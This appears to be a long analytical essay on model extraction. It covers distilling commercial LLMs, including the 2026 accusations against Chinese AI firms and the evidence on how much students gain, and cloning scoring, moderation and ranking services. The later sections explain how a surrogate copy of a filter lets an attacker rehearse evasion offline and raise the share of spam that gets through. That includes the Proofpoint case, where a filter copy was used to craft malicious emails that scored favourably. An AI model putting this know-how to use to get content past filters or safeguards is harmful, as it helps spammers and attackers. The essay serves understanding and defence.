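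Some customers can save money by distilling with the provider's permission. The arithmetic is the same as for copying, with any licence fee added to T. Customers can also cache answers and reuse them when the same input comes back, which requires no second model. If 30% of the company's messages were exact repeats, caching would save $330 of its $1,100 monthly bill with very little engineering. A surrogate could then reduce only the remaining $770.

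Users can also save money by sharing a flat-fee subscription or buying access from a reseller. Neither practice is model extraction, since the answers still come from the target, but the provider may forbid both. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, describes both practices. The agencies report that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers to cut costs. The companies also used proxy services known as "transfer stations", which the agencies describe as a way around regional restrictions and safeguards rather than a way to save money.

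In those cases, cheap access supported copying instead of replacing it. The agencies estimate that the campaigns used billions of tokens. At the $15 per million that Valdes Gonzalez lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output, each billion would cost $15,000, far more than the $55 query bill in the message-sorting example, so copiers have a reason to seek cheaper access. For someone who only wants answers, cheap access reduces the money a surrogate could save.

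An adversary using a stolen API key pays nothing for queries because the key's owner is billed for them. Copying the model therefore saves the thief no money until the owner notices the bill.

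## Building a competing product

A company that copies a model to compete with it sells access to the copy or releases the copy's files for anyone to download. It may win revenue from all of the target's customers, whereas a customer avoiding fees can save no more than its own bill. The company may also care more about saving time than saving money, since a new model probably earns most while it is still among the best.

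A competitor gains nothing from copying the target's mistakes, and may want its own model to behave differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of having the company's Claude models write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

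A competitor can also copy from several targets at once. The NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained on outputs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI models. A model that learned coding from one target and mathematics from another might have low fidelity to both and still be an excellent product.

A competing product trained on a commercial model's answers can do more than imitate that model, because a program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, which lets the developer discard the mistakes. Suppose the target model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. If the developer asks four times and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. Some officials nonetheless assume that such a product can't overtake its target. AP's *China hits back at US claims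 of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

Real attempts aren't independent, and the training data leave out problems that the target never solves. Still, the data contain fewer mistakes than the target's ordinary output. The developer can then continue with reinforcement learning, which has the surrogate attempt problems itself and rewards its successes. These steps don't guarantee that the surrogate will overtake the target, but together they remove the reason to assume it can't.

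### Which answers are worth most

Unlike the message-sorting company in the previous section, a competitor can't predict what customers will ask its surrogate to do, so it needs answers that cover many subjects and kinds of work. It doesn't need the same number of answers for each, however. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

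Hard tasks are usually the better choice. If a surrogate already gets 95% of routine questions right, a thousand of the target's answers to such questions include at most 50 correct ones that the surrogate would have missed. If the surrogate solves 20% of a set of hard problems and the target solves 70%, a thousand of the target's answers include at least 500 such solutions.

A surrogate learns more from those solutions if they include reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a language model produces before its final answer. Language models learn by raising the probability they assign to each successive token of the training text. A surrogate trained on a mathematics problem followed only by "42" gets practice in writing "42" but no help in working it out. A trace may run to thousands of tokens and include the steps, checks and abandoned attempts.

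Long traces are also expensive to train on. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large open models and had other models shorten them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length, which cut the number of training tokens to between 12% and 30% of the original. They also note that training on long traces encourages a model to be wordy, and a competitor would pay for the extra words in every answer to a customer.

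A developer can use the target to train a rival model without imitating the target's text. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way writes its own answers and learns which ones Claude rates highly.

Competitors also have a reason to copy the target's latest version. According to Anthropic, when a new Claude model came out during a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A customer whose surrogate already sorted messages well enough would have had little reason to switch.

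### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted coding and "agentic" skills, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks using software tools. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that the American companies considered this a breach of contract because the aim was to train directly competing models.

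Anthropic next accused Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes Anthropic's 10 June letter to two US senators about 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running campaigns to copy commercial AI services. The agencies said the campaigns had involved millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them.

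Two days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), with much larger counts than in February. Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that "May to July" means all 92 days:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
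| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are a poor basis for comparing companies because they cover such different periods. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's.

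The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together, but they suggest a sharp acceleration. If at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place by 5 June, at least 122 million took place in the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day compared with 640,000 before. However, Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba in the meantime, which would make the increase look larger than it was.

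The number of exchanges can also differ from the number of training examples. One coding task can take dozens of exchanges, because the model replies each time it uses a tool. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. The counts are better evidence of the companies' effort than of how much their models learned.

All these figures come from the accusers, and outsiders can't check them against the original records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the companies it accuses and used the campaigns in its February statement to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips. Its counts could still be accurate, and it is best placed to count requests to its own service. The agencies' agreement adds some support, but would add more if they had clearly gathered their evidence without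 the American companies' help.

### The denials

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the agencies on 9 September, calling the accusation "baseless and without legal basis", according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. AP reported that Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

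The companies have said much less. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. AI researchers consulted that month for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also found the evidence lacking, but they spoke before the September reports.

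DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP about the agencies' advisory. After Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request outside working hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often decline to discuss accusations that could lead to sanctions or lawsuits.

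The ministry is right that distillation is widespread. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distilling from closed APIs as a long-standing grey area, and gives American examples of distillation. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models, the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones, and xAI has distilled from OpenAI.

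These examples don't all support the charge of a double standard. Nvidia used models whose developers had released the files, whereas Anthropic doesn't even offer Claude in China. The xAI case is closer, because OpenAI sells access to its models but doesn't release the files. If the objection is to training a competitor on a closed model's answers without permission, it should apply to xAI as well. None of this shows whether the alleged exchanges took place, and the ministry's general defence of distillation would hold even if every count were accurate.

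### The relayed Kimi requests

One accusation in Anthropic's September report is hard to classify. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed the replies back. According to Anthropic, the customers thought Kimi had answered them, and Moonshot sent the requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

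If Moonshot had done only this, it would have been reselling Claude's answers under its own name, not copying the model. If Anthropic had then cut off its access, Moonshot would have been no better off than before.

The situation changes if the company keeps the exchanges and trains on them, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot did with "at least a portion" of them. Anthropic doesn't say how large that portion was, and its total of 23 million exchanges doesn't separate relayed requests from others. It could count the requests that reached its servers, but it had to infer what happened inside Moonshot, so it is less sure of that part of the accusation.

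A competitor can therefore use the same relayed request to serve a customer now and train the surrogate later. These requests are unusually good training data because they are exactly what its customers want answered, and the customers supply them for free or even pay to do so.

Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi, the electronics company behind the MiMo models, saved its users' conversations with MiMo and later ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave Claude's replies to those users, so on this account Xiaomi copied Claude without using it to serve customers. DeepSeek, like Moonshot, allegedly did both, but it relayed only selected requests from people using coding tools. DeepSeek could equally have selected those requests to collect coding data or to give demanding customers better answers.

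The customers lost privacy in each case. According to Anthropic, the requests included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, which reached an American company without their owners' knowledge.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' work?

NSA, CISA and FBI conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' AI development. In February, Anthropic had made the weaker claim that the advances of the companies it named depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

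The agencies' claim is true only if the companies trained their released models on the answers they collected. Those models must also be much better than they would have been with the best substitute for those answers. Shafran and colleagues' objection about buying labels elsewhere is weak for open-ended text, but a company could instead use traces from open models, as Griot and colleagues did, or from its own models. The benefit must also be large compared with what the companies gained from their own general training, reinforcement learning and engineering.

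The scale of the campaigns doesn't show how much the companies gained from them, since the data they collect may turn out to be useless or may save them a few weeks. Distilled text can be important even when it is a small share of the training data, because text used late in training can change a model's behaviour far more than its volume suggests. Ten billion tokens of distilled text, for example, would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

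The agencies also object that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek did say that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. At $15 per million tokens, the price used in the previous section, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 and add less than 3% to the published figure. If distillation saved DeepSeek a great deal, the saving was in research it didn't have to do, and adding the cost of the data would not show that saving.

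Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the claim. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have had later updates of R1 and V3 in mind, but that would not explain why the period they give ends before either American model came out.

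A similar difficulty arises with Kimi K3, which the agencies allege Moonshot trained on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3 was in the news by 23 July, so such data could have shaped only the last weeks of K3's training. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to other models. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out, but its report doesn't support their allegation.

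### How much a model gains

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the model trained on its answers the student. The best-known early evidence suggests that students gain little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the students' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless their training data had covered that task. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its knowledge. Starting from a stronger model helped much more than collecting more answers.

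That finding belongs to a period when students were weak and mostly learned from short chat replies. In January 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked solutions and trained several openly available models on them, as TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) recounts. The students got no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper on R1 (2025) gives these scores on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition:

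| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| R1 itself | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's solutions | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's solutions | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's solutions | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models come close to the comparison that the agencies' claim requires. Both started from the same kind of model, and the distilled one scored 25.6 points higher than the one DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, a large gap in a skill that competitors want.

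But the results also depend on the student. Training on the same 800,000 solutions brought the largest Qwen student close to R1 but left the smallest far behind, so Gudibande and colleagues' advice to start from a strong model still holds. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could use its exact reasoning traces, which providers of closed models try to hide. Distillation could not have produced R1's lead over its students. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond current limits might still need stronger starting models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

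Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives an even more favourable result for distillation. A student trained on a teacher's finished answers scored 55.0% on the same competition. Its score rose to 74.4% after further training in which it wrote its own attempts and the teacher assessed every token. Reinforcement learning reached only 67.6% and took about ten times as much computing. However, the token-by-token assessment requires the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which an API that returns only text doesn't provide. A company can therefore use this method more easily on its own models, or on open ones, than on Claude.

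### Exact traces or summaries

Providers of closed models commonly show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the exact trace. If a competitor learned much less from summaries, hiding the traces would protect most of what the competitor wants. OpenAI tested this in a study described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026).

The researchers started every training run from the same pretrained student. One version learned from what users normally see: final answers, reasoning summaries, and tool use. Another had access to the teacher's exact traces. The teacher did coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI wanted to know how much more cyber capability the student would gain from the exact traces.

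OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on exact traces usually did better after the initial training. After further training, it did better only when both students could use the largest amount of computing that OpenAI tested. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and the computing as the "inference budget", the amount a model may use while answering. ANI mentions the advantage at higher budgets but not the reversal at lower ones.

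The reversal may occur because a student trained on long, exact traces writes long reasoning of its own, which helps only if it has enough computing to finish. OpenAI takes the results to suggest that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support this for a competitor that can use plenty of computing on each answer, but a competitor selling cheap, quick answers might do better with the summaries.

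Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about hiding the traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that most tests of defences stop too early, because a real competitor would go on to use reinforcement learning. When they included that step, data easily available from current APIs improved a student model's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct even approximate traces.

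OpenAI and Javaheri et al. both found that reinforcement learning reduces the advantage of exact traces. They disagree about whether any advantage remains, possibly because their tasks and computing budgets differed. Neither measured how well a student would have done without any answers from the target. So if summaries work almost as well as traces, distillation may be very valuable in both forms, or the later reinforcement learning may account for most of the student's performance.

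In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert distinguishes between using distillation to start a behaviour and relying on it for final performance. A company might use Claude's answers to teach its model how to plan a coding task, and then improve the model through millions of its own attempts. Distillation could save that company months without being the core of its work, because most of the final performance would come from its own training. The agencies' description would fit better if the model's performance fell when the company retrained it without Claude's answers.

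Only the developers can run that test on their own models, and none of the six has published one. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can give "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. This finding and the R1 results make it quite likely that a competitor would get a worthwhile improvement from training on millions of Claude's answers. The evidence supports Anthropic's "in significant part" better than the agencies' "critical core", but even Anthropic's weaker claim depends on the companies having trained on what they allegedly collected.

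## Cloning a scoring or moderation service

Some companies use AI services to judge what other people submit. A spam filter scores messages for the company that receives them, a credit model scores applicants for a bank, and a moderation service flags comments for a website to remove. Spammers, applicants and commenters benefit from knowing a service's criteria even if they never buy the service.

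People judged by a scoring or moderation service can often learn about its rule without an account. A sender sees which messages get a reply, an applicant receives a decision, and a shop owner can look up where a search engine ranks the shop's page. In effect, they are querying the target model while someone else pays. But they usually see less than the paying customer. For example, a bank may get a score out of 100 when the applicant gets only a refusal.

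Scoring and moderation services are a type of target, not a motive. Avoiding fees, building a rival and preparing evasion describe what a copy is for, whereas this category describes what is copied. A copy of such a service, often called a clone, can therefore serve several purposes:

| Purpose | Who might want it | What the clone has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a score in advance | A loan applicant | The verdict on one realistic application and small changes to it |
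| Gaming a ranking | A seller or website owner | Which items come first |
| Selling a rival filter | A security company | The correct answers, not the target's mistakes |
| Evading the service | A spammer | The verdict on messages altered to get through |
| Auditing the service | A journalist or regulator | The target's verdicts, including its mistakes, in a form people can read |

Accuracy matters more than fidelity only for a clone used as a rival filter. For example, an applicant whom the bank will wrongly refuse wants a clone that predicts the refusal. Clones of the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs could serve the same purposes.

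Saving money is often a weak reason to clone a moderation service, because some of these services have been free. OpenAI kept its moderation model free for developers when it released a new version in September 2024, and Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is likely to seem, has also been free. Copying a free service saves no fees to offset the cost of training the copy. A website might still want a copy to keep its users' comments private, avoid query limits, or prepare for the provider closing the service. Free queries also make cloning cheaper for anyone with another purpose, such as a spammer.

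### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, two security researchers cloned part of Proofpoint's commercial email filter, which screens incoming email for other companies. The filter wrote scores from a spam model into the headers (lines of technical information that email programs normally hide) of the messages it processed. Customers used the scores to see how the filter had treated a message.

The researchers were Will Pearce and Nick Landers. According to MITRE ATLAS, which attributes the work to the firm Silent Break Security, they sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a model to reproduce them. They then studied the copy to learn what raised or lowered a message's score, and used this to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, and released their code and collected scores in *Proofpoint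 Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019).

In March 2020 MITRE published the finding as CVE-2019-20634 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. The entry covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to 8 September 2019. It rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", on version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. The score is higher because anyone on the internet could attempt the attack without an account, but lower because the attack is rated as difficult and the only harm listed is a small loss of confidential information.

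The entry records no loss of integrity, although it describes the attacker's goal as "delivering malicious emails". Adding a low loss of integrity would raise the score to 4.8 under the same formula, which is "medium". The low rating therefore depends partly on treating the attack as finished once the attacker has the model's secrets. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2019-20634* lists a score of 4.3 under an older version of the scale.

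Cloning also doesn't fit well in a catalogue built for software bugs. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files the flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for programs that compare two things wrongly. But Pearce and Landers needed only a filter that worked as designed and showed its scores to outsiders.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives 3.7 as the company's own "revised" score, so the official rating may not be an independent judgement. The company didn't deny that the scores could be copied. It argued that the copy covered only one part of a larger system:

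- The engine in question, called MLX, detects spam. Proofpoint doesn't use it to detect viruses or malware.
- The copied score is an intermediate result, which the product doesn't use directly to block messages.
- The "vast majority" of customers also used a second spam engine, which updates in real time and scores messages separately for each recipient.
- Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes.

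Proofpoint also recommended a setting that would keep scores out of messages returned to outsiders. Customers could remove the scores from the headers altogether, and the company said this would not weaken the filter.

For these reasons, the copy shouldn't be called a clone of Proofpoint's whole service, but it may still have been useful to an attacker. An intermediate score can still influence the final decision, and some customers evidently relied on MLX without the second engine. Frequent updates make a clone obsolete only if they change the verdicts it has learned. A new rule against one spam campaign might barely change how the filter treats other messages.

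Extra layers don't always make a system harder to fool, either, because how the system combines them matters more than how many there are. In another MITRE ATLAS case from 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that Cylance's antivirus software had a second model whose favourable verdicts overrode the main model's, so an attacker had to fool only the second. Proofpoint's second engine may have worked quite differently.

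It is unclear how well the Proofpoint attack worked. MITRE ATLAS says the researchers bypassed the live system, while the CVE entry claims only that an attacker could obtain favourable scores. If Proofpoint is right that the copied score doesn't decide what gets blocked, an email with a favourable score could still be blocked. None of these accounts gives the number of malicious emails tested or the share that got through.

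The case is good evidence that outsiders could train a model on a commercial filter's scores without subscribing to the filter. MITRE ATLAS classes the case as an "exercise" rather than an "incident", and it doesn't show that criminals have done the same.

Proofpoint's *AI Model Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection and withholds the company's training methods to protect them. This secrecy would not have stopped Pearce and Landers, who trained their copy using only messages and scores.

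### Why overall fidelity misleads

Even a high fidelity figure for a clone can hide failures where they matter most. Suppose a filter removes every message that scores 50 or more out of 100, and someone tests a clone of it on 10,000 messages, of which 500 lie near the threshold. The clone disagrees with the filter about 200 messages, and 150 of those are near the threshold:

| Messages | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
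|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| All others | 9,500 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

A clone with 98% fidelity can still be little better than chance at matching the filter on messages near the threshold. A clone that guessed at random, with even odds, on each of those 500 messages and matched the filter on all the others would be expected to reach 97.5%.

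The clone and the original service tend to disagree near the threshold, because small errors change the verdict only there. If the clone's scores are off by four points, it will still remove a message that should score 90 and pass one that should score 10, but it may get the verdict wrong on one that should score 48.

The threshold is also where a clone would help applicants most. Someone just below it could be accepted after a small change, provided the clone is right about what to change. Applicants with excellent records don't need a clone, and those with hopeless records can't do much with one.

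Overall fidelity can mislead even more when one verdict is much more common than the other. If a moderation service approves 95% of comments, a program that approves everything has 95% fidelity, although it misses every comment the service removes.

How much the 70% matters depends on how freely someone can change what they submit. A spammer who can rewrite a whole message might aim for a score of 30 instead of 49, so a four-point error makes no difference. A loan applicant can't double her income, so she needs a clone that is reliable close to the threshold. The 150 disagreements matter to a company selling a rival filter only if its filter is wrong more often than the target.

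### What explanations give away

An outsider needs examples near the threshold to make a clone reliable there, and explanations can supply them. A bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned $3,000 more. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It reveals the outcome of two applications instead of one, since the applicant learns that her real application was rejected and that a similar one with a higher income would be approved. The threshold lies somewhere between them.

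Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, measured how much this helps an outsider. They trained neural networks on three public collections of records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, who will reoffend within two years and who will default on a credit card. They then copied each network with and without explanations. For the ordinary copies they used all the records they had set aside for the attacker. For the copies made with explanations they used no more than 1,000:

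| Target's task | Fidelity without explanations | With explanations, 100 queries | With explanations, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US census) | 81.3% (8,059 queries) | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| Reoffending (Florida) | 85.0% (1,192 queries) | 89.1% | 93.4% |
| Credit card default (Taiwan) | 88.5% (4,948 queries) | 96.9% | 98.0% |

The attacker in these tests didn't know the target network's design, but knowing it made little difference. For all three tasks, 100 queries with explanations gave a more faithful copy than over a thousand queries without them.

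The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage, because the ordinary copies were poor. Those for income and credit card default were right about 76.1% and 77.9% of test cases, almost exactly what they would have scored by always giving the more common answer, so they may have learned little else. Aïvodji and colleagues note that ordinary extraction can suffer when one answer dominates, and that explanations correct this by pairing every refusal with an approval. An outsider could also correct the imbalance by choosing or weighting the training examples more carefully, which would narrow the gap.

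The outsider in these tests also had real records from the same population as the target's training data. When the researchers sent the income model randomly generated records instead, 1,000 queries with explanations produced a copy with a fidelity of only 84% to 86%. This was still slightly better than the ordinary copy made from real records.

A refused applicant normally receives only one explanation, so the finding is more worrying for a service that explains its decisions on demand, such as an online eligibility checker. A loan broker who sees many customers' refusal letters could also collect enough explanations to clone the scoring system without submitting any false applications.

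A provider can't simply stop explaining its decisions, because honest applicants need the same information. Aïvodji and colleagues cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring explanations for automated decisions that significantly affect people. They also found that suggesting several possible changes for each decision, which helps applicants choose a practical one, made the copies match the original more closely.

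### Imitating a search ranking

An item's place in a ranking depends on the other items as well as its own score. A website owner wants to know how to rank above competitors, and the results page already shows who is ahead of whom.

*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether someone who sees only the order of a target model's results could copy the model. The researchers trained their copy on pairs of passages to prefer whichever one the target ranked higher. They needed neither the target's scores nor human judgements of relevance.

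A list of results provides many such pairs. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023) describes a similar method that uses the first 29 results for each query. That gives 29 × 28 ÷ 2 = 406 pairs per query, or 81,200 from 200 queries. The pairs overlap heavily, since if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. Still, 200 queries to a filter that only accepts or rejects would give just 200 verdicts.

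One of the models Liu, Kang and colleagues copied was MiniLM, a publicly available ranking model. They scored MiniLM and the copy on how close to the top each placed the first relevant passage, with 100 as the best possible score. MiniLM scored 90.1 and the copy 89.9, so a searcher would hardly notice the difference. But the copy's top ten results included only about 77% of MiniLM's, so a website owner who relied on the copy would be wrong about two or three of the top ten for a typical search.

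Some of the 77% agreement may have little to do with copying, since good ranking models, like good image classifiers, tend to agree anyway. Two ranking models trained the same way from different random starting points shared 75% of their top ten results.

The copy differed from the target but was still useful for manipulating its rankings. The researchers used the copy to choose short pieces of text to insert into passages that the target had ranked between 995th and 1,000th. Nearly 98% of the passages rose in the target's ranking, and nearly 40% reached the top 100. However, these passages had a lot of room to rise, and a top-100 place is worth little to a website owner if searchers look only at the first page.

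*EMPRA* (2024) describes attacks that use a generic ranking model trained on public data, so someone trying to manipulate a ranking may not need a clone.

A cloned ranking model also needs maintenance, because both the documents and the target change. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) simulates this by adding and deleting documents and retraining the target. The researchers continued training their copy on new results from the target, which took less work than starting again but required more queries.

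These experiments used research models that rank passages by their text. Commercial search engines can also use signals such as links and clicks, which a clone trained only on text can't reproduce. The results make it plausible that outsiders could copy the text-ranking part of a search engine, but provide little evidence about whether they could copy the whole engine.

### Cloning a score to audit it

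Researchers can clone a scoring model to check whether it treats people fairly. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) did this using scores that had already been released, without querying the models. This is not model extraction in the strict sense, but the copies serve the same purpose as ones made through an API.

They trained two models on the same people. The "mimic model" learned to predict the score that each person had received, while the "outcome model" learned to predict what had actually happened, such as whether the person defaulted on a loan. Both add up a separate contribution from each feature, and sometimes from pairs of features:

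prediction = constant + contribution of age + contribution of income + …

An auditor can plot each contribution and compare the two models. If the mimic model adds more risk for an age group than the outcome model does, the original score may overstate that group's risk. The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which groups to check.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose rules they knew something about. One score estimated whether someone stopped by the New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered exactly those numbers and gave no weight to anything else. The Chicago police had released 16 facts about each person but said their risk score used only eight. The mimic model gave weight only to those eight, which did not include race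 or sex.

The method worked less well on COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from a Florida county through a public records request. Tan and colleagues' mimic model was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale, so a defendant couldn't rely on it to predict their own score. More complex models did no better.

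More scores of the same kind would probably not have helped. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the typical error only from 2.00 to 1.98. The researchers suspected that COMPAS used facts missing from the released records, and tested for this. If a missing fact affects both the score and the real outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The two models' errors had a small positive correlation for COMPAS (0.10 to 0.13), but almost none for the other three scores the researchers audited.

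This weakens the audit's most serious finding. The mimic model assigned higher risk to African Americans, and lower risk to white people, than the recorded outcomes justified. COMPAS may have been biased, or the mimic model may have used race as a stand-in for missing information correlated with it. Tan and colleagues add that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination, in which case comparing scores with them could understate the bias.

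## Testing evasion offline

An attacker who wants to get a spam message, a malicious file or a banned picture past an AI filter may have to try many versions. On the live service, each attempt may cost money and count towards a rate limit. The provider also has a record of every failure, and can use it to block the account or train the filter. An attacker with a surrogate, a copy of the filter that they run themselves, can test as many versions as necessary at almost no cost and without the provider seeing them.

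A surrogate also gives the attacker more information than the live filter does. The filter may return only "accept" or "reject", but the attacker can read the surrogate's exact scores and parameters. The attacker can use the parameters to calculate a gradient, which shows how much each small change to an input would raise or lower the score.

Building the surrogate normally takes queries to the target, so the provider can see part of the preparation. But those queries don't have to contain anything harmful, and the provider sees none of the failed attempts the attacker later tests on the surrogate.

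### How much rehearsal helps

The value of offline testing depends on the transfer rate t, the proportion of items that fool the surrogate that also fool the target. An attacker who sends the target m items that fooled the surrogate can expect m·t of them to succeed.

Suppose 2% of a spammer's messages get past a filter without the spammer testing them offline first. If the spammer sends 1,000, about 20 get through. Now suppose the spammer sends 1,000 messages that have already fooled a surrogate. If t, the share of these that also fool the filter, is 40%, about 400 get through, and the filter still receives only 1,000 messages.

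If the spammer only screens messages, without altering them, it needs at least 20,000 to find those 1,000. Only 2% of all messages fool the filter, so at most 2% fool both the filter and the surrogate. Messages that fool both make up 40% of those that fool the surrogate, so at most 5% of all messages fool the surrogate (2% ÷ 40%). Sending all 20,000 to the filter would also have produced 400 successes, but with 19,600 failures on record instead of 600. Screening in this case hides 19,000 failures from the provider and creates no new successes.

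An attacker can alter each message until it fools the surrogate, which is the attacker's copy of the service. The alterations may then get messages past the real service that it would otherwise have blocked. Most experiments test altered items.

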